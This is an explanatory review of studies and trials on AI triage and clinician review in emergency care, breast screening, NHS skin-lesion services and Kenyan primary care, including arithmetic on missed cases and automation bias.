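Heerschap and colleagues report misses among the sickest patients. They used 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital, to compare two triage tools for patients to use before they reach hospital. In one, GPT-5.2 chose the urgency level. In the other, a statistical model calculated the level from age, sex, the main complaint and a list of symptoms, and a language model only wrote the text.

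| Compared with the nurse's level | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all patients | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Over-triaged, all patients | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Under-triaged, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Under-triaged, acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Under-triaged, level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Under-triaged by two or more levels, level 1 patients | 1.9% | 45.1% |

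GPT-5.2 under-triaged about one patient in eight overall, but two in three of those at level 1. It assigned nearly all of these under-triaged level 1 patients to level 2. This might make no difference to someone at home, since either level should bring them to an emergency department, but it could delay life-saving treatment for someone in a waiting room. Neither tool had the vital signs that the nurses could measure, so missing information explains some of the disagreement.

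On 40 repeated cases, the statistical model gave the same level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. Although the statistical model was more consistent, it missed more patients than GPT-5.2 at every point in the table. This was despite the researchers testing it on the same records they had used to build it, which usually makes a model's results look better.

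A smaller study of 500 patients found a similar pattern on a three-level scale. According to *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department*, which summarises the study, the most accurate AI model under-triaged 26.5% of yellow-coded patients and 42.6% of red-coded ones, the most urgent group. Triage nurses under-triaged 3.1% and 3.4% of these groups. All the raters chose the same category for only 23.8% of patients.

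### Better diagnosis and who can go home

Models have done better against doctors at diagnosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians read the same notes and listed possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

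| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The gap was widest at triage, where o1 was right for 51 patients and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. Newer models would probably do better than o1, which dates from 2024.

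This result cannot show who should have gone home, because the sample included only patients the hospital had admitted and nobody the emergency department had sent home, rightly or wrongly. The study's first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team chose the patients. The triage notes also contained the nurse's urgency level and presumptive diagnosis, so a person had already done the triage.

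Even a reliable diagnosis would not settle whether to refer a patient. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with an ache around the navel, 95 have a passing stomach upset and five have early appendicitis. A model that ranks stomach upset first for all of them names the right diagnosis 95% of the time, but a service that sent patients home on that basis would miss all five cases of appendicitis. With a referral threshold of 2%, all 100 would need a same-day appointment because each has a 5% risk of appendicitis.

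Brodeur and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 18 teaching cases by counting how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. An earlier version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors did.

In tests by Heerschap and colleagues, the tool that named the right diagnosis more often did not judge urgency better. On 12 cases of stroke, heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), each run 20 times, GPT-5.2 named the condition as its main diagnosis in 69% of answers, compared with 45% for the tool with the statistical model. But GPT-5.2's most common urgency level was correct in six of the 12 cases, compared with eight for the other tool. With so few cases, the difference in urgency could be chance.

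Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre more on triage and where the patient goes next than on diagnostic accuracy. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the study did not examine which patients o1 got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

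### The pooled estimate

Some record studies compare a tool's predictions with whether patients later became critically ill. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) combined four such studies to get the pooled area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874 mentioned earlier. All four appeared between 2018 and 2021 and tested older machine-learning methods, not large language models. One of them, *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, used triage data from 135,470 adult visits.

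Conventional triage scored between 0.74 and 0.80 in the same studies on this measure of how well a tool ranks ill patients above well ones. The results varied so much that Ashour and colleagues expect a tool in a new setting to score anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. They rated only one of the review's 14 prediction studies at low risk of bias. The others fell short mostly because of weaknesses in the analysis.

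In a comparable test on children's records, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5-mini pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 visits. The model picked the child with the more urgent condition 73% of the time. It was less accurate when the children were closer in urgency, and these are the comparisons that matter most near a threshold.

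Even if a tool ranks patients well, the service must still choose the score above which to refer them. If the scores of critically ill patients and other patients follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.874 could catch 63% of the critically ill while flagging 10% of the others. Lowering the threshold could raise the share caught to 90%, but the tool would then flag 37% of the others.

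For their estimates of missed cases, Ashour and colleagues therefore used only studies that reported accuracy at a particular threshold. They calculated, for 10,000 visits,

missed cases = 10,000 × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

false alarms = 10,000 × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

once for the AI and once for standard triage. The differences between the two gave the earlier estimates of 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Where a study did not report how many patients were critically ill, they usually assumed 5% to 10%.

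At a prevalence of 5%, those results correspond to a gain in sensitivity of 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points and a loss in specificity of about 0.5 to 1.3 points. The same changes would be much less attractive in a service where only 1% of patients are critically ill. There, the AI would avoid about two to eight misses and add roughly 47 to 125 false alarms. If the low estimates are paired with each other and the high ones with each other, that is 16 to 20 added false alarms for each avoided miss, compared with three or four at 5% prevalence.

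The calculation also assumes that a tool keeps its published accuracy in a new hospital and that staff act on every flag. Ashour and colleagues describe the results as illustrations that depend on their assumptions, not as observed effects on patients.

### What the records leave out

Errors in staff labels can affect comparisons between models. In the Korean study, physicians rechecked 50 nurse ratings, 14 of which were non-urgent, and raised four of the 50 to a more urgent level. All four could have been among the non-urgent ratings, so up to 29% of those 14 could have been too low. Lee and colleagues found that sensitivity ranged from 11% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 91% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap far too wide for faulty labels to explain. But label errors could easily reverse the order of two models that score within a few points of each other.

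Missing follow-up is harder to correct because the records don't identify the patients whom staff missed. Nedos and colleagues did not follow patients up, and even studies based on outcomes can lose track of patients who fall ill elsewhere. Suppose a hospital's records show 100 critically ill patients and a model flags 95 of them. If another 20 went home and collapsed later, and the model would have flagged only five of those, the model's true sensitivity is 83%, not 95%.

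A clinician's reasoning also shapes many notes. A doctor who writes that a headache was sudden and the worst of the patient's life has already asked the questions that make the case easy. Heerschap and colleagues warn that their case histories may reflect what physicians concluded after seeing the patient. An earlier study of 10,000 pairs of visits also took its histories from physicians' notes, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024).

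*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* compared six models' urgency ratings with the recorded urgency levels. When the models read completed records, the best reached a weighted kappa of 0.70. The researchers also turned the records into conversations between a nurse and a patient, and let the models decide when they had enough information. On 50 of these conversations, the best model reached only 0.30, while three clinicians each reached at least 0.89. Language models had written those conversations, but the six models also did worse on conversations written by clinicians than on completed records.

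A record may also lack a symptom because nobody asked about it. The statistical model that Heerschap and colleagues tested treated every undocumented symptom as absent. If nobody had asked the woman with the ache around her navel about bleeding, her result would have been calculated as if she had none.

Most of these studies also have few or no patients from one end of the urgency scale. Lee and colleagues had none from the two most urgent levels, because asking for consent to record them might have delayed treatment. The German study covered only people who walked in. Heerschap and colleagues studied only admitted patients, and just 43 of the 10,030 were at the two least urgent levels. Even if GPT-5.2 had assessed all 43 correctly, its true error rate for such patients could still be about 7%, so the study cannot establish whether it can tell who is safe at home.

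Researchers could fix some of these problems with the records they already have. They could show the model only what staff had typed by triage, and ask senior clinicians to re-rate a random sample that includes patients whom both the nurse and the model rated low. They could also link each visit to death registrations and other hospitals' admissions.

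## Trials and working services, with and without clinician review

Unlike old records, trials and working services can show what happens to patients once a clinic acts on a model's decisions, if someone follows up the patients. The best evidence on how much human review a service can remove comes from breast and skin cancer, where software reads images.

### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

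European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's AI arm, in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The scores were calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each one. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, after reading a scan themselves, switched on marks that highlighted suspicious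 areas. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI arm therefore had fewer readings, but each reader had more help, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at screening, but interval cancers come closest to a count of missed cases because they are diagnosed regardless of the screening result. The table combines the figures from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

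| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI arm, and interval cancers did not rise. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the upper limit of 1.18 fell just inside their margin. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the result is compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000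 women.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, as in the control arm, the AI arm's sensitivity would have been 78%. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of cancers in both arms, but doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which suggests that the AI arm was mainly finding clinically important ones.

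In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, including those with the lowest scores, and the 342 scans that the software failed to process got standard care. A radiologist could therefore catch a cancer that the software had rated as low risk. The trial supports lighter review of low-risk cases, but it did not test using the software without a radiologist.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot came closer. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) compared two strategies on scans from the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, scans that the software rated low risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach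 finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer, and the increase was too large to pass the trial's non-inferiority test.

Because both strategies ran side by side, no woman depended on the software alone. Any cancer that the standard readers found in a scan the software had cleared would have counted against the AI strategy, which still had the higher detection rate. But that rate could hide missed cancers in the cleared scans, since extra cancers found with AI support would offset them. Cancers that both strategies missed would not appear in either detection rate.

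### Skin lesions discharged without a clinician

DERM, the skin-lesion software, already discharges NHS patients on its own. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and a fixed algorithm gives a suspected diagnosis. If the suspected diagnosis is benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with the result and advice on when to seek help again. If it is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case. A service can pay for a second read, in which a dermatologist checks the lesions that DERM has cleared. NICE puts the price at £30 per referral for a DERM assessment, plus £17 for the company's second read.

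*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that DERM was going live across 18 NHS trusts in South East England. Its maker, Skin Analytics (2026), says 25 trusts already use it and it has assessed more than 250,000 patients. The company estimates from modelling that up to a third of urgent referrals in the region could be discharged before a first outpatient appointment, freeing 13,500 consultant hours a year.

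The company's records from NHS services show a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, according to NICE. These records cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had both a hospital assessment by a recent version of DERM and a final outcome usable for calculating sensitivity. The NICE committee's outside assessors estimated that if DERM's own sensitivity is 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%. At the two trusts Thomas and colleagues studied, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges.

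On these figures, about 600 (6%) of 10,000 urgent referrals have skin cancer. DERM, with a sensitivity of 95%, clears 30 of them, and the combined process, with a sensitivity of 98%, clears 12, so the second read recovers 18. To find those 18, dermatologists must check everyone DERM has cleared, and that number depends on DERM's specificity. Thomas and colleagues measured specificities of 70% to 73%, whereas the company assumed 42% in its economic model for NICE, based on real-world data.

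| Per 10,000 referrals | Specificity 73% | Specificity 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without cancer whom DERM clears | 6,862 | 3,948 |
| Patients with cancer whom DERM clears | 30 | 30 |
| Second reads needed | 6,892 | 3,978 |
| Cancers recovered | 18 | 18 |
| Second reads per cancer recovered | 383 | 221 |
| Cost per cancer recovered, at £17 a read | about £6,500 | about £3,800 |
| Discharges overturned, if readers overturn 45% | 3,101 | 1,790 |

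The second read appears to take less work at the lower specificity only because DERM clears 40% of patients instead of 69%, and dermatologists have to assess the rest anyway. The 40% figure seems closer to practice. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles. If DERM clears 40% of the remaining three-quarters, it discharges 30% of all referrals, which matches the figure in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Leaving out unsuitable lesions reduces both the reads and the recovered cancers, so the reads per recovered cancer stay about the same if those lesions are no more likely than the others to be cancer.

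Overturned discharges may be a greater burden than the reading itself. At a 45% overturn rate, second readers would keep about 170 people without cancer on the urgent pathway for each cancer recovered, or about 100 at the lower specificity. Both figures are well above NICE's 3% threshold, which implies about 32 needless referrals per missed cancer. But an overturned discharge is often less of a burden than a new referral, because a hospital dermatologist may close the case soon afterwards.

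A reader who overturned 45% of discharges at random would recover 13 or 14 of the 30 cancers, which makes 18 only a modest improvement on these figures. But the overturn rate and the gain in sensitivity come from different data, so combining them may understate what the readers add.

In NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a government-commissioned study of four NHS sites, second readers overturned 754 of DERM's discharges (36%) and found seven cancers among them, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. This implies about 2,100 second reads, or 300 per cancer found, which is between the two estimates in the table. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754. The evaluation found no evidence that second readers had wrongly discharged anyone, based on patients who returned within six months. If that is right, the readers caught every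 known cancer by overturning about a third of the discharges, which is much better than chance. But six months is short for slow-growing cancers, and patients told that a lesion is harmless may not come back.

### Keeping or dropping the second read

Skin Analytics argues for dropping the second read because doing so would free up capacity. In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company estimates that autonomous use saves a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000, compared with using a second read. At £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 reads, so the company's figure also fits the lower specificity. England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacant full-time posts in 2021, according to a national report that NICE cites, so time spent rechecking harmless lesions delays other patients.

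NIHR ARC KSS's economic results weakly support the same conclusion. In hospital services, DERM with the second read returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, and could return £2.00 without it. In a small community service, removing the second read would have lowered the return from £1.10 to £1.00. A separate analysis found slightly better health effects without the second read at every site, but the evaluators called that analysis broadly inconclusive because of inconsistent data.

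The main argument for the second read is the number of people affected. England has more than 650,000 urgent skin referrals a year. If DERM discharged 30% of them, about 195,000 people would leave the pathway without seeing a dermatologist. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence as a Medical* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues) reports negative predictive values of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. At those rates, roughly 1,000 of those discharged each year would have skin cancer, including about 200 with melanoma. A second read might find more than half of the 1,000, though dermatologists working without DERM would miss some too.

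In its press release, Skin Analytics describes the 99.5% as how often DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer", but discharging every patient unseen would be right 94% of the time. The figure is more useful read as one patient with skin cancer in every 200 discharged.

Second readers can also help with lesions that are not cancer. DERM recognises only a few types of benign lesion. Clinical experts told NICE that people with other skin conditions might leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and have to wait for a routine appointment. A dermatologist could often name the condition from the photograph. In interviews, patients and staff found the second read reassuring. Some staff opposed removing it at this stage, while others would accept its removal once there was more data.

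NICE's draft guidance recommended more research before wider use. The final version, published in May 2025, lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. The recommendations were unchanged at NICE's last review, in March 2026. NICE requires clinician review for people with black or brown skin and regular monitoring of DERM's performance. It lists clinician review for other patients as an extra precaution to use when necessary.

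NHS England advises sites to consider starting with a second read. Once a site is confident in how it uses DERM, it "can move to autonomous use", except for patients with black or brown skin, who should have a second read throughout the three years. Skin Analytics describes this as a recommendation to move to autonomous use, but NHS England's wording only permits it. The company says the exception adds a second read for about 2% to 4% of patients.

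A hospital cannot work out how many cancers DERM misses there from a starting period with a second read. An average trust receives about 4,320 urgent skin referrals a year, according to NIHR ARC KSS. If DERM discharges 30% of these patients and one in 200 of those discharged has cancer, it will clear six or seven people with cancer in a year, and the second reader will find about four of them. In three months, the hospital should expect to find one. The starting period is more useful for catching practical mistakes, such as blurred photographs or staff submitting lesions that DERM cannot assess. Hospitals have to rely on pooled data from many sites to decide whether the miss rate is acceptable.

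In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues reported results from autonomous use at two hospital sites, covering 8,391 patients. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) does not name the software but describes it as having Class III certification. Skin Analytics says that DERM is the only AI certified for autonomous use in that class. Of the patients asked, 86% agreed to an autonomous decision. The software marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged on its decision alone. Dermatologists who read the remaining photographs discharged about another quarter.

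The researchers report that false negatives were rare and that they found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. However, at a rate of one cancer per 200 discharges, 10 to 13 of the patients the software discharged would have had skin cancer.

They also estimate that the service saved 2,851 clinician hours, a 62% gain in capacity. However, they compared it with face-to-face appointments, and reading photographs saves time even without AI. Staff in NIHR ARC KSS's evaluation described a "transformational" effect on capacity, but the evaluators could not tell whether it came from DERM or from the switch to photographs. Saving clinician hours also does not necessarily shorten waits. Across the NHS trusts that have adopted AI triage for skin lesions, the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis has not fallen consistently.

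### A language model advising clinicians in Kenya

A large trial of a language model in Kenya measured patient outcomes, but clinicians made all the decisions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, run most consultations there. As an officer typed notes into the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer could follow the advice, change it or ignore it.

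The researchers randomised 103 officers, of whom 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, a delayed or missed referral, and death. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

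| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This favours the tool, although the raw percentages slightly favour the group without it. The split between the two groups varied by clinic, which could explain the reversal. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics with higher failure rates also had a larger share of patients in the tool group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

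The adjusted estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Its results are consistent with a modest benefit and make a large increase in failures unlikely. They provide much less evidence about rare, severe harms, and Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

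Officers with the tool wrote better notes. Reviewers were more likely to rate their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, with odds ratios of about 1.7. But patients did not measurably do better, so a supplier's evidence that its tool improves notes should not count as evidence that it prevents missed cases.

One reason for the small effect may be that officers often did not take the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the model raised when it judged something in the notes to be wrong or harmful. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the physicians considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6%. The physicians also rated 42 pieces of advice (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, which officers could reject in the trial but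 which would have taken effect if the model had acted autonomously.

The trial is closer to language-model triage than the imaging studies are, because the model worked from ordinary clinical text. But an officer had already seen the patient and written the notes, so the model did not work from the patient's own account. The researchers also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so the trial did not test how well the tool recognises obvious emergencies. The results support giving clinicians this kind of advice, at about four US cents per patient, but not letting a model decide who needs to see a clinician.

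### A risk model for triage nurses

Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool in three emergency departments of one US health system. The tool is not a language model, though it is sometimes cited as evidence for AI triage in general. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), it uses machine learning, fitted separately to each hospital, to calculate the risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission from the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. It then uses set thresholds to convert those risks into a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the decision.

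The researchers compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3, the middle level, fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The number of visits at the two most urgent levels hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), although total visits rose by 9%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 minutes of the drop to the tool.

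Moving patients out of the crowded middle level is useful if they really are less ill. But wrongly moving an ill patient from level 3 to level 4 would also shorten the queue, so shorter stays are not evidence of safety. Levin and colleagues, some of whom have ties to the tool's maker, were studying the hospitals' finances. The comparison was not randomised, and the departments introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital.

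The results do not transfer to a chatbot that reads messages from people at home. The tool used measured vital signs, a nurse was beside the patient, and the risk estimates were based on each hospital's own data. A language model could use the same design, though, by estimating the risk of particular outcomes and letting the service choose the thresholds.

### The second-read sums for language models

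The arithmetic of the second read does carry over, because it does not depend on the type of model. If *q* is the share of cleared patients who have the condition, and *c* is the share of those missed cases that a second reader catches, then

second reads per case recovered = 1 / (*q* × *c*)

For DERM at 73% specificity, *q* is 0.44% and *c* is 60%, which gives the earlier figure of about 380. If a general practice used a language model to sort online messages from 10,000 patients, 1% of whom needed to be seen the same day, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would clear 8,920 patients, including 10 who needed same-day care. If a clinician reading the cleared messages caught 60% of those 10, the practice would need about 1,490 reads for each missed patient caught. If 5% of patients needed same-day care, it would need about 290.

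A practice might reasonably accept more reads per case than a skin clinic does. A typed message may take less than a minute to read, and untreated appendicitis can become dangerous within days, whereas a basal cell carcinoma usually grows over months or years. But the practice cannot assume that its clinicians would catch 60% of the misses. A dermatologist looks at the same photograph that DERM analyses, and the signs of cancer are often visible in it. For patients like the woman with the ache around her navel, whose messages may contain too little information, *c* could be close to zero.

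MASAI's way of choosing cases for a second reader is also harder to copy with a language model. The trial's software gave every scan a calibrated score, so radiologists could concentrate on the highest-risk tenth. A language model can output a confidence score, but in the ChatGPT Health test that score did not identify the wrong answers. DERM's algorithm stays fixed until its maker releases a new version, whereas a supplier can change a hosted language model without notice, which may change *q* and *c*.

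## How well clinicians catch a model's misses

A clinician can catch a missed case only if the service shows it to them. Suppose a general practice has a doctor check only the patients its model flags as urgent. If the model files a woman with an ache around her navel under self-care, the doctor never sees her message and can't catch the mistake, however careful they are.

Let *Se* be the model's sensitivity, *c* the share of its misses that the service sends to a clinician, and *r* the share of those that the clinician catches. (The earlier sums for the second read used *c* for the catch rate, which is *r* from here on.) Then

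final sensitivity = *Se* + (1 − *Se*) · *c* · *r*

When clinicians review only flagged patients, *c* is zero, so the final sensitivity cannot exceed the model's. It can be lower, because clinicians may dismiss patients the model correctly flagged. If they dismiss a share *d* of the true cases they review, the first term falls from *Se* to *Se*(1 − *d*).

The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 people, 100 of whom need referral, screened by a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. We assume that a reviewer catches 60% of the misses they see, about the rate for the second read of skin lesions, and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true cases they see.

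| What clinicians review | Patients reviewed | True cases referred, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 90 |
| Flagged patients only | 1,080 | 85.5 |
| A random half of cleared patients | 4,460 | 93 |
| All cleared patients | 8,920 | 96 |
| Everybody | 10,000 | 91.5 |

Checking flagged patients is still useful for cutting needless referrals. If the doctor correctly dismisses half of the 990 false alarms, the practice avoids 495 referrals and misses 4.5 true cases, or 110 referrals avoided for each case missed. This is worthwhile only if one missed case does less harm than 110 needless referrals. A practice that adds this kind of review to make its model safer will instead miss more cases.

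Reviewing every patient does worse than reviewing only the cleared patients, because the doctor may mistakenly dismiss some of the 90 true cases the model flagged and has only 10 misses to find. With this model, full review lowers sensitivity below that of the model alone once doctors dismiss more than 6.7% of the flagged true cases. That limit falls as the model's sensitivity rises, reaching 3.2% for a model with 95% sensitivity.

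### Doctors shown wrong advice

The main threat to *r* is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have overruled it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers separate errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. A wrongly cleared patient can lead to both, because the clinician sees a recommendation of self-care and no mention of the danger sign.

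*Augmentation or erosion?* describes early evidence from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

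Researchers have since run a similar test with a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

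Physicians who received the unaltered advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received the flawed set. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Scores for diagnostic reasoning, which also covered the evidence and the next steps, were 14.0 points lower with the flawed set. These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, accuracy on the three with flawed advice was only about 62%. Even that may overstate how well physicians catch errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

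The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of useful help, and it overstates that harm. The same applies to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with radiology residents. Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of 150 assessments with a correct risk estimate and 67.3% of 150 with a deliberately wrong one. Junior residents performed worse with the wrong estimates, while advanced residents' performance held steady.

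To isolate the effect of bad advice, researchers need to know what each doctor answered before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded these initial answers from 46 physicians, nearly all past residency, who each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and cites it, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so every wrong answer CORA gave was its own. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

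| | Decisions | Physician correct alone | Physician correct after seeing the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Model wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The model helped overall (bottom row), and that result alone would favor using it. But *r* depends on the questions the model got wrong (the row above). Physicians working alone answered 52% of these correctly, compared with 73% of the rest, so the questions the model got wrong were often hard for people too. Seeing the model's wrong answer lowered physicians' accuracy from 52% to 34%. In the screening example, reviewing all cleared patients would find 5.2 of the 10 misses at the 52% rate and 3.4 at the 34% rate.

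The study used exam questions from one specialty, and choosing the wrong option differs from clearing an ill patient. It still provides the closest available estimate of *r* for a language model, because it used natural errors and recorded what the physicians thought beforehand.

Other experiments show weaker effects. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected an error in 29. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not the rate at which pathologists gave in to wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the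 notes of doctors who had the chatbot's report from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the report, but the comparison did not test what they did when it was wrong.

### Why rare misses are easy to overlook

The advice in these experiments was often wrong, including in half of the vignettes for one group in Pakistan, and a working service would never accept a model with that error rate. In the screening example, only 10 of the 8,920 cleared patients (one in 892) need referral, so a doctor who reads 100 cleared messages a day will see a missed case about once every nine working days. On the other days, agreeing with the model is always right, and a doctor who stops reading closely gets the same results as one who doesn't. A doctor who misses an ill patient will probably never find out.

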